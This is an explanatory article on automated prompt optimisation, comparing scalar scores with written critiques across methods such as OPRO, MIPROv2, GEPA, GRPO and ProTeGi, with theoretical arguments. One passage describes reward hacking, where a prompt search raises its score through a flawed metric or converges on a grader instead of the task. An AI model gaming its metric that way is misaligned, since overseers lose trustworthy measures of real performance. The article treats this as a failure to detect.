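# Written feedback versus a single score in automated prompt optimisation

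## Prompt search, scores and written feedback

Prompt search, or automated prompt optimisation, is the automatic search for instructions that make a fixed language model, or a program of several model calls, do better on a task. A prompt is the text the model receives before it answers, usually standing instructions followed by a question or document. People can write the instructions themselves, but small changes of wording have large effects that are hard to predict, which is a good reason to search. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared instructions for PaLM 2-L, a Google model, on a set of school arithmetic problems. The model answered 71.8% of the problems correctly with "Let's think step by step", 58.8% with a wordier instruction to the same effect, and 34.0% with no instruction. The best instruction their search found began "Take a deep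 breath" and reached 80.2%.

The search uses a task model and an optimiser model. The task model performs the task, and its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed throughout. The optimiser model reads an account of the task model's performance and writes a new prompt for it. One language model can fill both roles, but developers often pair a strong optimiser with a cheap task model because the task model runs far more often.

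For each attempt, the optimiser may receive a single number, called a scalar score, and it may also receive written feedback, such as an error message or a critique. Written feedback takes effort to produce, lengthens the optimiser's input, and can be wrong. Whether it is worth having is therefore an open question, and the answer depends on what one hopes to gain from it.

### A small program and its parts

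A program can answer factual questions with three model calls. The first writes a search query, the second summarises the documents the search returns, and the third answers the question from the summary. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) optimised a longer program of this kind with an optimiser of the same name. Their questions came from HotpotQA, a collection in which each answer needs facts from several Wikipedia articles.

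Each model call, with its own prompt, is a module. Agrawal and colleagues formally define a module as a prompt, a set of weights, and a description of its inputs and outputs. Ordinary code decides which module runs when. Prompt search changes only the prompts. The starting prompts can be very plain, and one of theirs was, in full, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query."

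A metric is the procedure that turns an output into a score. For short factual answers, it can be a few lines of code. The *Metrics and evaluation* page in the manual for DSPy, a widely used framework for such programs, describes an exact-match metric that lowercases the program's answer and the reference answer, strips punctuation and articles, and checks whether they match. Longer outputs need a looser metric, often another language model acting as a judge. A rollout is one run of the program on one question, together with its evaluation. Rollouts take time and money, so Agrawal and colleagues define the problem as finding the prompts with the highest expected score on the task using at most a fixed number of rollouts.

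### One turn of the search

Suppose the question is how many people lived in 2011 in the archipelago that contains a certain small parish. The query module searches for the parish and retrieves an article about it. The summary gives the parish's population, and the answer module repeats that figure. But the right answer is the population of the whole Madeira archipelago, where the parish lies, so the metric returns 0.

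A turn of the loop has four steps. GEPA, with its usual settings, goes through them like this:

1. Run. The program answers a small batch of three training questions under its current prompts.
2. Evaluate. The metric scores each answer, and the optimiser's software collects any text that the run or the evaluation produced.
3. Propose. The optimiser model reads this material and rewrites the prompt of one module, here the query module.
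4. Accept or reject. The program answers the same three questions with the new prompt. If the average score has not risen, the software discards the prompt. If it has, the prompt joins a pool of candidates and goes on to a larger set of validation questions.

The turns continue until the budget runs out, and the candidate with the best average on the validation questions wins.

What the optimiser can do in the third step depends on what it receives. According to DSPy's *GEPA in depth*, if a metric returns only a number, the optimiser gets a generic caption instead of a critique, such as "This trajectory got a score of" 0. That 0 could mean that the query was wrong, the summary dropped the crucial figure, the answer module misread a good summary, or the answer was right but in a form that exact match rejects. DSPy also records a 0 by default when the metric itself crashes.

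Suppose the optimiser also receives this critique: the search found the article on the parish but not the article on Madeira, which the question needs, so the query should name the wider region. The optimiser can turn that almost directly into an instruction. For HotpotQA, Agrawal and colleagues supplied slightly plainer feedback, a list at each stage of the relevant documents that the program had still to retrieve. The prompt their search produced advises the query module to look for what the first search missed. One of its examples covers this case: when the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question asks for that of the wider region, search for "Madeira archipelago population in 2011".

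### Where written feedback comes from

The easiest written feedback to obtain is the raw trace, which a run produces anyway. Agrawal and colleagues separate the execution trace, the text that the models produce while they work, from the evaluation trace, the text that the environment produces while computing a score. A compiler's error message belongs to the evaluation trace, and most systems discard it once they have the score. In *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026), the optimiser receives the full, unsummarised sequence of tool calls, arguments and responses.

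Other designs keep almost none of the trace. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Lineage Is Memory*, gave their optimiser one line per failure, with the input, the program's answer and the expected answer. In *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026), a wrong answer produces a message with the expected answer and a request for a revision. Neither design includes a judgement about the cause, so the optimiser has to diagnose the failure itself.

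A language model can also write the diagnosis. In one set of prompts from *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025), a model comments on each output, turns those comments into advice about the prompt, and then writes a new prompt. However, a model can produce a fluent explanation even when it cannot identify why the program failed. *HERO* (2026), which concerns programs that write code, treats such reflection as unreliable without outside evidence. Its optimiser therefore reads execution results and traces from failures and also from successes, which show what to keep.

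Human comments are the third source. People who grade outputs often explain their grades, and GEPA can attach those explanations to the training examples and pass them to the optimiser. Because the grader may have read a different output from the one the current prompt produces, the comment may not fit the current output as well.

Written feedback may contain little information about the error. *ContraPrompt* (2026) gives the task model a message after a failure and lets it retry the question. When the score is below 0.3, the message is "Your previous answer was incorrect. Think more carefully." This gives the model no more information about its error than a low score would. The message names the type of error only for partial failures.

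### Directional and non-directional feedback

A more useful division is by what the optimiser can infer from the feedback. *The Importance of Directional Feedback for LLM-based Optimizers* (Nie, Kolobov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a cup of coffee. "This coffee is too hot for me" is directional feedback because it shows that the next cup should be cooler, though not what the right temperature is. A complaint that the temperature is "not quite right" is non-directional. It identifies the problem as temperature rather than acidity, roast or sweetness, but doesn't show whether the next cup should be hotter or colder. With score-only feedback, the optimiser learns only how good the cup was.

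| Feedback | Coffee | Poem with a fixed number of syllables per line | Question-answering program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directional | "This coffee is too hot for me" | The syllable count of a line, and whether to raise or lower it | The query should name the wider region, not the parish |
| Non-directional | The temperature is not quite right | How many lines break the rule | The fault lies in the query |
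| Score only | 2 out of 10 | The share of lines that keep the rule | 0 |

The coffee remarks and the poem column come from Nie and colleagues, while the coffee rating and the last column extend their scheme. The types of feedback sometimes overlap. If a poem's length is known, the number of bad lines can be calculated from the share of good lines, so the non-directional feedback here adds only a reminder of what the score measures.

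Someone who sets the temperature of a coffee machine directly controls what the customer complains about, but an optimiser controls a prompt, and the complaint usually concerns an output several steps downstream. Feedback that the answer should have been Madeira's population shows how the answer should change. The optimiser must still work out that the query module caused the error and that changing the answer module's prompt would be useless. Finding the part of a prompt or program that caused a success or failure is called credit assignment.

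Researchers use the term "non-directional" differently. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a bare score. Nie and colleagues, whose scheme the rest of this discussion follows, use it only for feedback that contains more than the score.

### The two jobs of a score

Written feedback seldom removes the score from the loop. Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers*, write a broad class of methods as a single update:

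$$p_{t+1} = \Pi\left[\,p_t \oplus \rho(p_t, \phi_t)\,\right]$$

Here $p_t$ is the current prompt and $\phi_t$ is the feedback on it. The function $\rho$ generates a proposed change, $\oplus$ applies the change, and $\Pi$ determines whether the new prompt replaces the old one. A score can be used in $\phi_t$ to guide the next proposal and in $\Pi$ to determine whether the new prompt is accepted.

An optimiser that runs on scores alone uses them both to guide revisions and to decide which prompts to keep. Most methods that use written feedback use it to guide revisions but still accept or reject prompts by score. Even when guiding revisions, the feedback usually supplements the score rather than replacing it. GEPA's optimiser model, for example, reads the current prompt, the trace, the score and the feedback text together. The acceptance test does not use the text, so a prompt that scores badly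 is rejected however good the critique is, and a flawed metric still determines which prompts are kept.

Yang and Shi encountered a mild form of this. One of their tasks was to sort bank customers' queries into twelve categories that the starting prompt did not name, though the optimiser could read the correct names in its feedback. The loop kept a rewrite only if it scored higher than the current prompt. Early rewrites that changed only the format scored 0, the same as the starting prompt, so the loop discarded them and started again from the same place. Two of the ten runs never scored above 0. The rewrites were poor, but the all-or-nothing score also gave the loop no partial progress to build on.

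Sampling noise also affects the decision to accept a new prompt. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $m$ questions has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, measured a $\sigma$ of about 0.48 on a set of graduate-level questions. This gives a standard error of about 15 percentage points for a batch of ten questions and about 28 for a batch of three. Testing the old and new prompts on the same questions cancels some of this noise, which is why Liu and colleagues fix one set of questions for the whole search. Many decisions will still be wrong, however good the advice behind the proposed prompt.

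There are exceptions to this pattern. Singh and colleagues' own method has no acceptance test. A coding agent analyses a stored collection of runs, writes one new prompt, and stops. The system in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) uses its acceptance test as a source of written feedback. When a grader rejects a proposed prompt, the optimiser receives the reasons as text and may revise the proposal up to three times.

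### Four senses of "better"

Claims that written feedback works better can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Written feedback may be better in the sense that it needs fewer rollouts (runs of the program) to reach a given score. Counting rollouts makes sense when each run is slow or expensive, but it can make written feedback look more efficient than it is. Liu and colleagues, following GEPA's convention, count only calls to the task model, which leaves out the optimiser's own reading and writing. The size of that omission depends on whether it is measured in tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge) or money. Yang and Shi found that reflection, the step in which GEPA's optimiser reads feedback and writes a prompt, used only 2% to 15% of all tokens. But DSPy warns that reflection often costs more than evaluation when a strong, expensive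 model does it and a cheap one runs the program.

A claim that written feedback works better than a single score may mean that it leads to a higher final score on the same budget. That final score is likely to be too high if it was measured on the same questions the search used to select its prompts, because the winner of many noisy comparisons has usually had some luck.

Testing a prompt on unseen examples is stricter than testing it on the examples used to improve it. Agrawal and colleagues give the optimiser the full text of the training questions, use the validation questions only for their scores, and keep a separate test set. This separation matters particularly for written feedback, which can carry details of individual questions into the prompt. For example, feedback on one question might produce an instruction to search for Madeira, which fixes only that question, rather than an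 instruction to search for the wider region, which might fix many.

Finally, it may mean less metric exploitation, also called reward hacking, which is raising the score through a flaw in the metric without doing the intended task better. Suppose the developers of the question-answering program relax exact match, so that any reply containing the right answer scores 1. A prompt that makes the answer module list every number in the summary would now score well. A held-out test cannot expose this, because the same metric scores the unseen questions. Written feedback might help, since a critic could object to the lists. But feedback can also steer the optimiser towards what the grader scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* notes that its own retry loop, in which the optimiser accumulates the grader's objections, can make the search converge on the grader instead of the task. Detecting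 that requires a second check on the outputs, independent of the metric that drove the search.

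## Theory: what a single score leaves out

The program that failed on the Madeira question has a query module, a summary module and an answer module. Any one of them could be at fault, or any two, or all three, which makes seven possible explanations. A score of 0 rules out the case in which all three modules worked correctly, but it doesn't distinguish between the seven explanations.

Information theory measures this in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. If all eight cases are equally likely before the run, a score of 0 rules out one of them, which gives about 0.2 bits. Picking the right set from the remaining seven takes another $\log_2 7$, or about 2.8, bits.

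### Working out which module failed

Averaging over many questions makes the score more precise but still doesn't show which module is failing. Suppose the modules succeed or fail independently, and the program is right only when all three succeed. An accuracy of 60% could then have either of two causes, which would need quite different repairs: the query module works 60% of the time and the other two always work, or each module works about 84% of the time.

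*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) treats credit assignment as one of the two central difficulties of prompt search, along with coming up with good prompts. It assumes a metric for the whole task but no labels or metrics for the intermediate steps. An optimiser can still assign credit by experiment, and the paper describes three ways to do it.

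Greedy search changes one module at a time and measures the score after each change. This keeps the optimiser from attributing a change in score to the wrong module, but it is slow, and a fault in one module can hide the benefit of repairing another. If the query and summary modules are both faulty, repairing the query module alone leaves the score at 0, and the optimiser may discard the repair. In preliminary tests, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found greedy search no more effective than the alternatives and considerably slower.

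Another option is a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score of untried combinations of prompts from the scores of combinations already tried. It can capture joint effects, but it only chooses among prompts that already exist. The third option is to show the optimiser model a history of prompts and scores and have it infer how much each prompt contributed while it writes new ones. The simplest version of this treats the score of the whole program as the score of each module's instruction, so a good query prompt gets a low score if it ran alongside a bad summary prompt.

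Scores therefore contain information about which module failed, but it is spread over many runs, whereas a trace can supply some of it in one. If the article on Madeira never appears in the search results, the query module (or the search engine behind it) has failed, whatever else went wrong. But one failure can mask another in a trace too, so this trace doesn't show whether the summary module would have kept the right figure if it had received the right article.

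### Bits and noise in an accuracy score

Accuracy on 50 pass-or-fail questions can take 51 values, so it carries at most $\log_2 51$, or about 5.7, bits of information. The list of individual results can carry up to 50 bits, and averaging discards which questions failed. Much of the 5.7 bits also reflects luck. If every true accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely beforehand, the observed accuracy provides, on average, only about 2.3 bits of information about the true one.

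The standard error measures how much a score varies by chance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$ for an accuracy $\bar{s}$ on $n$ pass-or-fail questions. At 60% accuracy on 50 questions, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 74%.

Now suppose a rewrite raises the true accuracy from 60% to 63%. An experimenter who wants an 80% chance of detecting the gain, at the usual 5% significance level, needs about

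$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}200$$

independent questions for each prompt. With 50 questions each, the better prompt comes out ahead only about 62% of the time, counting ties as half.

The figure of 4,200 applies when each prompt is tested on separate questions. If both prompts are tested on the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the requirement halves to about 2,100. Answering each question more than once also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in a model's answers typically contributes more noise than the choice of questions. In an example from Miller, where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question four times halves the variance of the average, but using four times as many questions would quarter it for the same number of rollouts. Repetition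 therefore makes sense mainly when labelled questions are scarce.

A search can make progress even if many of its decisions are wrong, so it doesn't have to run 4,200 questions at every step. It needs that many only to confirm that a particular step helped. Written feedback doesn't remove this requirement, because a prompt based on a critique needs the same test as one based on a guess. But good critiques may lead to bigger improvements, which are much easier to detect. A gain of 15 points instead of 3 needs only about 150 questions per prompt.

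### Searching with values and with directions

The usual theoretical argument for written feedback is adapted from numerical optimisation. Zeroth-order search uses only the function's value at each point tried, while first-order search uses the gradient. The gradient lists the slope along each adjustable quantity and shows the direction of steepest improvement.

If a coffee machine has only a temperature dial, ratings for two cups, one brewed at 90 degrees and one at 80, are enough to show which way to turn it. With 20 dials, someone who changes one at a time needs 21 rated cups to learn which way to turn each, a baseline cup plus one for each dial. A customer who could comment accurately on all 20 settings would give the same information after one cup.

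Turning one dial at a time isn't necessary. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, analyse methods that nudge all $d$ dials at once in a random direction $Z$. The change in value, divided by the size $u$ of the nudge, approximates the slope in that direction:

$$\frac{F(\theta+uZ)-F(\theta)}{u}.$$

Multiplying this slope by $Z$ gives an estimate that averages out to nearly the true gradient over many random directions. Each estimate is noisy, and the error after a given number of steps can be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as large as with real gradients. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, making up this difference takes about $d$ times as many steps.

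*Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that no method using only values can avoid these extra queries, even when the values are free of noise. The result covers convex functions (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms) of limited steepness. To get within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, gradient methods need on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ queries, while methods that use only exact values need on the order of $d \times \min(d, 1/\epsilon^2)$, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 dials and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, that is roughly 10,000 queries instead of 100. Directions therefore save many queries, but the saving is proportional to the number of dials, not exponential.

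Nie and colleagues extend the idea to text and define directional feedback as a generalisation of the gradient. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because nobody has defined a small step between prompts such as "search for the parish" and "search for the wider region". They have to assume that useful feedback exists and that the optimiser model changes the prompt as the feedback implies. They also suggest that a language model might infer something like a slope on its own from enough earlier prompts and their scores, but they leave open whether this happens.

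### The convergence argument in Feedback Descent

Lee, Boen and Finn (2025), in *Feedback Descent*, turned the comparison into a proof about an idealised case. In their method, an evaluator compares a new text with the best one so far and returns a preference and written reasons. A language model reads the accumulated reasons and writes the next version. For the proof, they replace the text with a point $z$ in a continuous space, its quality with a function $r(z)$, and the critique with a direction $v_t$. A revision is then a step of size $\eta$ in that direction:

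$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \eta v_t.$$

They need four conditions:

- Quality varies smoothly. A constant $L$ limits how fast the slope can change.
- Wherever quality falls short of its maximum $r(z^\star)$, the ground slopes, and the slope is steeper when the shortfall is larger: $\frac{1}{2}\|\nabla r(z)\|^2 \geq \mu\,(r(z^\star)-r(z))$. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz, or PL, condition. It excludes plateaus and minor peaks where a search could get stuck.
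- The critique is right on average: the expected value of $v_t$ is the true gradient times some positive number $\alpha$.
- The random error in the critique has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the gradient.

The proof takes a few lines. Smoothness limits how much of a step's gain the curvature can eat up. The two conditions on the critique give the expected gain in terms of the steepness of the slope, and the PL condition converts steepness into a share of the remaining shortfall. With a suitable step size, each step multiplies the expected shortfall by at most

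$$1-\frac{\mu\,\alpha^2}{L\,(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)}.$$

For example, let $L/\mu = 10$ and $\alpha = 1$. With perfect critiques ($\sigma = 0$), the factor is 0.9, and 44 steps close 99% of the gap. With very noisy critiques ($\sigma = 3$), the factor is 0.99, so the search still converges but needs about 460 steps to make the same progress. The formula doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, which is why Lee and colleagues call the convergence dimension-free.

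But this depends on how much each critique covers. Lee and colleagues also work out the case where each query reveals the slope along one randomly chosen coordinate. The variance $\sigma^2$ then equals $d-1$, and the number of queries again grows in proportion to $d$. Real critiques probably fall in between. A comment that the query should name the wider region covers one aspect of one prompt, though a good critic will pick an aspect that matters instead of a random one.

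Their account of the alternative is too pessimistic. They write that methods restricted to values or binary preferences slow down exponentially as the dimension grows, but their lower bounds cover only grid search, which tests every point on a grid, and random search, which draws $N$ random points and keeps the best. Random search leaves an expected error of order $N^{-2/d}$, so halving the error in 20 dimensions takes about 1,000 times as many samples. Neither method uses earlier scores to choose the next point. The test function in the proof is a perfectly round hill, and a search that did use earlier scores could solve for the peak from $d+2$ exact values at well-chosen points, or 22 values in 20 dimensions. Optimisers that work from scores usually use earlier ones, so the factor of $d$ from the convex theory is a fairer comparison than the exponential one.

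Lee and colleagues do not claim to have proved anything about prompts. They describe the results as "motivation rather than rigorous guarantees" for text, and they call textual feedback approximate and occasionally contradictory. It is still useful to see which conditions a prompt would break:

- Small changes of wording can move accuracy by many points, so quality isn't smooth in any obvious sense.
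- The bank-query task of Yang and Shi, where rewrites that changed only the format all scored 0, is a plateau of the kind that the PL condition excludes.
- The limit on random error means that critiques must become more precise as the prompt approaches the optimum. A critic that always finds something to complain about, even in a nearly perfect prompt, violates it.
- A critic that habitually blames the wrong module is not right on average, and averaging more of its critiques doesn't help.

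### Learning when only the feedback is visible

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses learning from written feedback without using slopes or distances. In its setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives feedback in words. Each action also earns a reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. This makes the problem harder than ordinary prompt search, where the optimiser usually sees the score as well. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses compared with taking the best action every time.

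The feedback and the reward both depend on a hypothesis, a text that describes the problem fully enough to determine them. For the question-answering program, an action would be a choice of prompts, and a hypothesis would describe what the questions require, for instance that they often concern the region around the place they name. The agent doesn't know which hypothesis is true, but Xu and colleagues let it work out what reward any action would earn under any hypothesis. They also give it a verifier, a function that returns 0 when a hypothesis is consistent with the feedback on an action and a penalty when it is not.

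The paper illustrates the verifier with a coin whose chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent guesses heads and the feedback is "match", which rules out 0 but leaves the other two hypotheses. This feedback carries no more information than a reward of 1. If the agent guessed wrong and the feedback added that the coin seems to favour tails, the verifier could also count that comment against the hypothesis of 0.5.

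The last assumption is that the feedback is unbiased. For every action, the true hypothesis must fit the feedback at least as well on average as any other hypothesis, though individual comments can be wrong.

How fast the agent can learn depends on what Xu and colleagues call the transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each action's reward is still uncertain after the feedback on the earlier ones. A reward is uncertain if two hypotheses both fit all that feedback but predict clearly different rewards for the action. When the dimension is small, the agent needs only a few rounds of feedback to learn everything that matters for the reward. The dimension is infinite when the feedback is random text.

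The paper's main example is a hidden solution of $L$ steps, with $|S|$ options at each step. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table below applies the paper's formulas, which leave out constant factors, to three modules, each with ten candidate prompts, of which exactly one works.

| Feedback | Transfer eluder dimension | Three modules, ten prompts each |
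|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are right | $\lvert S\rvert^L$ | 1,000 |
| Position of the first wrong step | $\lvert S\rvert \times L$ | 30 |
| Correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 3 |
| The full solution | 1 | 1 |

A combination lock works the same way. If a three-digit lock opens only on the full combination, a thief may have to try all 1,000 settings. A thief who can tell which wheel is the first wrong one can solve the wheels one at a time. The advantage is exponential because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of wheels, while the work per wheel stays the same. It depends on having feedback that locates the error and a reward that gives no credit for partial success. If the reward rose a little with each correct wheel, the thief could solve the lock from the reward alone.

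Xu and colleagues also prove, more generally, that learning from feedback is no harder, by their measure, than learning from the reward itself, provided the feedback lets the verifier tell apart any two hypotheses that differ in reward. A critique that states or implies the score meets this condition, but a vague one may not. The result also applies to an ideal learner, whereas irrelevant text can distract a language model.

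The HELiX algorithm keeps every hypothesis that still fits the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, it takes that action. Otherwise it tries the action that is best under the most optimistic surviving hypothesis. Its regret provably grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

In practice, a language model has to stand in for the verifier and generate the hypotheses. Xu and colleagues tried this on Battleship and Minesweeper, where HELiX earned more reward than a model that reasoned through a single hypothesis at a time, but used about four times as many tokens. They also checked ten games of Battleship by hand and found that the true hypothesis was among the candidates at about 96% of steps. Both agents received the same feedback, so the experiment does not compare written feedback with scores. The game software also generated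 that feedback from the actual board, so it was always correct, whereas a language model's critique may be wrong.

### When the feedback is wrong

Xu and colleagues allow for some verifier error. If the verifier's average loss for the true hypothesis can exceed the minimum by up to $\Delta$, their regret bound gains a term that grows by order $\sqrt{\Delta}$ each round, and more feedback does not remove it. Random errors slow the agent down, but systematic errors keep its losses from falling below a certain level, much as in the Feedback Descent argument.

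In the three-module program, a diagnosis quickly becomes less informative as the critic makes more errors. Suppose exactly one module is faulty, each is equally likely to be the faulty one, and the critic names one of them. A critic that is always right provides $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information. A critic that is right 80% of the time, with its errors split evenly between the other two modules, provides only about 0.7 bits, and at 60% accuracy it provides 0.2. A critic that always names the answer module is right a third of the time but provides no information. The accuracy of real diagnoses has to be measured by experiment.

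Feedback can also be true but irrelevant. "The answer is too long" may be accurate for a reply that failed exact match because it named the wrong population, but in Xu and colleagues' terms, it rules out no hypothesis that matters for the reward. The optimiser may well rewrite the prompt in response anyway, and only the noisy acceptance test can then keep that rewrite out of the final prompt.

### Format and information

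These arguments don't require the feedback to be in words. In the lock example, a single number, the position of the first wrong step, reduces 1,000 attempts to 30. In another example from Xu and colleagues, an agent must find a hidden string of $L$ zeros and ones. If it is rewarded only for the complete string, it may need up to $2^L$ attempts, or about a million for a string of 20. If each position is marked right or wrong, it can flip the wrong digits and succeed on its second attempt. Xu and colleagues describe these marks as feedback in words, although a list of 20 bits is enough to record them.

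A better-designed score would also let the agent find the string quickly. If the score were the share of correct digits, the agent could flip one digit at a time, keep each flip that raised the score, and find the 20-digit string within about 21 attempts. The exponential gap in this example therefore comes from the all-or-nothing reward, not from the use of a number. Zhang and colleagues describe exact scalar feedback as "low dimensional in format but not necessarily low information".

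Comparing text with a scalar therefore mixes the question of what form the signal takes with the question of how much information it contains. The table separates the two for a run in which only the query module failed, assuming that every signal is accurate.

| Signal | Format | Sets of faulty modules still possible | Suggests a repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One number | Seven | No |
| "The answer was wrong" | Text | Seven | No |
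| Two of three modules passed | One number | Three | No |
| Query 0, summary 1, answer 1 | List of numbers | One | No |
| "Only the query was at fault. It should name the wider region" | Text | One | Yes |

The list of sub-scores locates the fault as well as the critique does, but it doesn't include the repair. A developer could supply even that as a code from a fixed menu, but someone would have to anticipate which repairs the menu needs. Sub-scores also need a check for each module, which Opsahl-Ong and colleagues assume the developer doesn't have. Language is convenient because a critic can describe a fault that nobody had planned for, and because the optimiser model can already infer a good deal from such descriptions. These practical advantages may be large, but the theorems don't measure them.

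When an optimiser does better with written critiques than with accuracy alone, the result is hard to interpret because critiques both change the format of the feedback and add information. To isolate the effect of language, an experimenter would have to give the comparison optimiser the same facts as numbers or codes. Lee and colleagues removed or shuffled the critiques in their molecule-design experiments, which tests whether the content matters but not whether it has to be in words.

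## How optimisers turn a score or a critique into a new prompt

A score can rank prompts but doesn't show how to write a better one, so methods that work from scores need another source of new wording. OPRO has a language model add to a list of scored prompts, while MIPROv2 has one write a set of candidates before the search begins. GRPO needs no new wording because it changes the task model's weights instead of the prompts. ProTeGi, TextGrad, Trace and GEPA draw new wording from written feedback, but they must work out from a criticism of an output which prompt to change and how.

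### OPRO: a list of prompts and their scores

OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) is the 2023 method that found the "Take a deep breath" instruction. At each step, the optimiser model read a single text, which Yang and colleagues call the meta-prompt. It contained:

- up to 20 of the best instructions so far, each with its accuracy on the training questions, in order from worst to best
- three training questions with their correct answers and a marker where the instruction would go
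- a request for a new instruction, different from the old ones, with as high a score as possible.

The software sampled eight new instructions, tested them on the training questions and added each to the list with its score. Better instructions gradually replaced weak ones on the list. Yang and colleagues put the best instructions last because that order worked better in their tests. This may be because language models tend to imitate text near the end of their input.

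The meta-prompt showed what the task looked like but not what the task model had answered, so the optimiser had to guess why one instruction beat another. When the past attempts are numbers, a language model can sometimes infer from their scores which way to move next. In a preliminary experiment, Yang and colleagues asked models to find two hidden numbers from earlier guesses and the error of each guess. When the error fell as the guesses went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of the three models they tried to guess (8, 4) next.

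Prompt wording has no numerical scale, and combining two prompts can produce one that scores worse than either. On the school arithmetic problems, PaLM 2-L scored 60.5% with "Let's solve the problem together" and much higher with "Let's think step by step", but only 49.4% with a combination of the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step". Sampling eight candidates at each step gives the search some protection against such unexpectedly poor prompts.

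### MIPROv2: choosing among candidates written in advance

OPRO optimised a single prompt. Extending it to a program with several modules means assuming that the program's score fairly measures each module's instruction. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues built MIPRO in 2024 to relax that assumption. MIPROv2, the version in DSPy, separates writing prompts from working out which ones help.

The software first collects worked examples by running the program on training questions. When the final answer scores well enough, it saves the input and output of every module in that run, which can later go into the modules' prompts as demonstrations. This treats every step in a run as good if the final answer is good, which isn't always true. For example, the answer module might give the right population for Madeira from its training after a useless search, and the search query would then be saved as an example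 for later queries.

Next, a language model writes several instructions for each module. Its input contains a summary of the training data, a summary of the program and some of the worked examples, but no account of what went wrong in failed runs.

The software then searches for the best combination of instructions and examples. Agrawal and colleagues ran MIPROv2 with 18 candidate instructions and 18 candidate sets of examples when they compared it with GEPA. If a program has three modules, each with its own 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples, there are $18^6$, or about 34 million, combinations. The software can test only a tiny fraction of them, so it uses a surrogate model called a tree-structured Parzen estimator to choose which to try. The estimator divides the combinations tried so far into better and worse ones, then tends to select new combinations whose ingredients are common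 among the better ones and rare among the worse. Each trial uses a small random batch of questions. At intervals, the software takes the combination with the best average score across its trials and tests it on the full set of questions. It returns the combination that scores highest on the full set.

If none of the 18 query instructions advises naming the wider region, no amount of further scoring will add that advice.

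### GRPO: changing weights instead of prompts

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. Agrawal and colleagues use GRPO as the baseline for learning from scores without written feedback.

The model answers the same question several times, and each output $i$ in the group earns a reward $r_i$. GRPO compares that reward with the rest of the group:

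$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The result, $A_i$, is the output's advantage. Training makes every token of an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In a group of 12 runs, the size Agrawal and colleagues used for programs, three right answers would each have an advantage of about 1.7 and the nine wrong ones about −0.6. If all 12 runs fail, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than related methods because an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group.

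The original method assumed one model call per run. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to programs that make several. The adapted method groups corresponding calls from different runs, such as every first call to the query module, and gives each call the reward of its whole run. A good query can therefore receive a low reward because of a later module's mistake, and these misleading rewards average out only over many runs.

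*DeepSeekMath* also describes a version of its training method in which a second model scores each reasoning step, rather than only the finished answer. A token's advantage is then the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that end at or after it. These scores give some information about where an answer went wrong, even though they are purely numerical.

GRPO limits how far each update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy, but it does not test each update before deciding whether to keep it.

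### ProTeGi: critique the errors and keep the best few

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced the textual gradient, a written critique used in place of a numerical gradient. The numerical gradient of an error points in the direction that increases the error, so the search steps the other way. Likewise, in the paper's method, ProTeGi, the critique described what made the prompt bad, and the edit was meant to remove it.

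ProTeGi worked on single prompts for classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or sarcasm. With the default settings, one round went like this for each surviving prompt:

1. Run the prompt on 64 training examples and collect the errors.
2. Show a language model the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have led to them.
3. Have the model edit the prompt once for each reason.
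4. Have it paraphrase each edited prompt twice.
5. After repeating this for other groups of errors, pick eight of the new prompts at random as candidates.

The critic inferred the cause of the errors from the prompt and the misclassified examples. ProTeGi did not rely entirely on the critiques. For each group of four errors, it generated four edited prompts and eight paraphrases of those edits, so two thirds of the new prompts came from rewording an edit without guidance from a critique.

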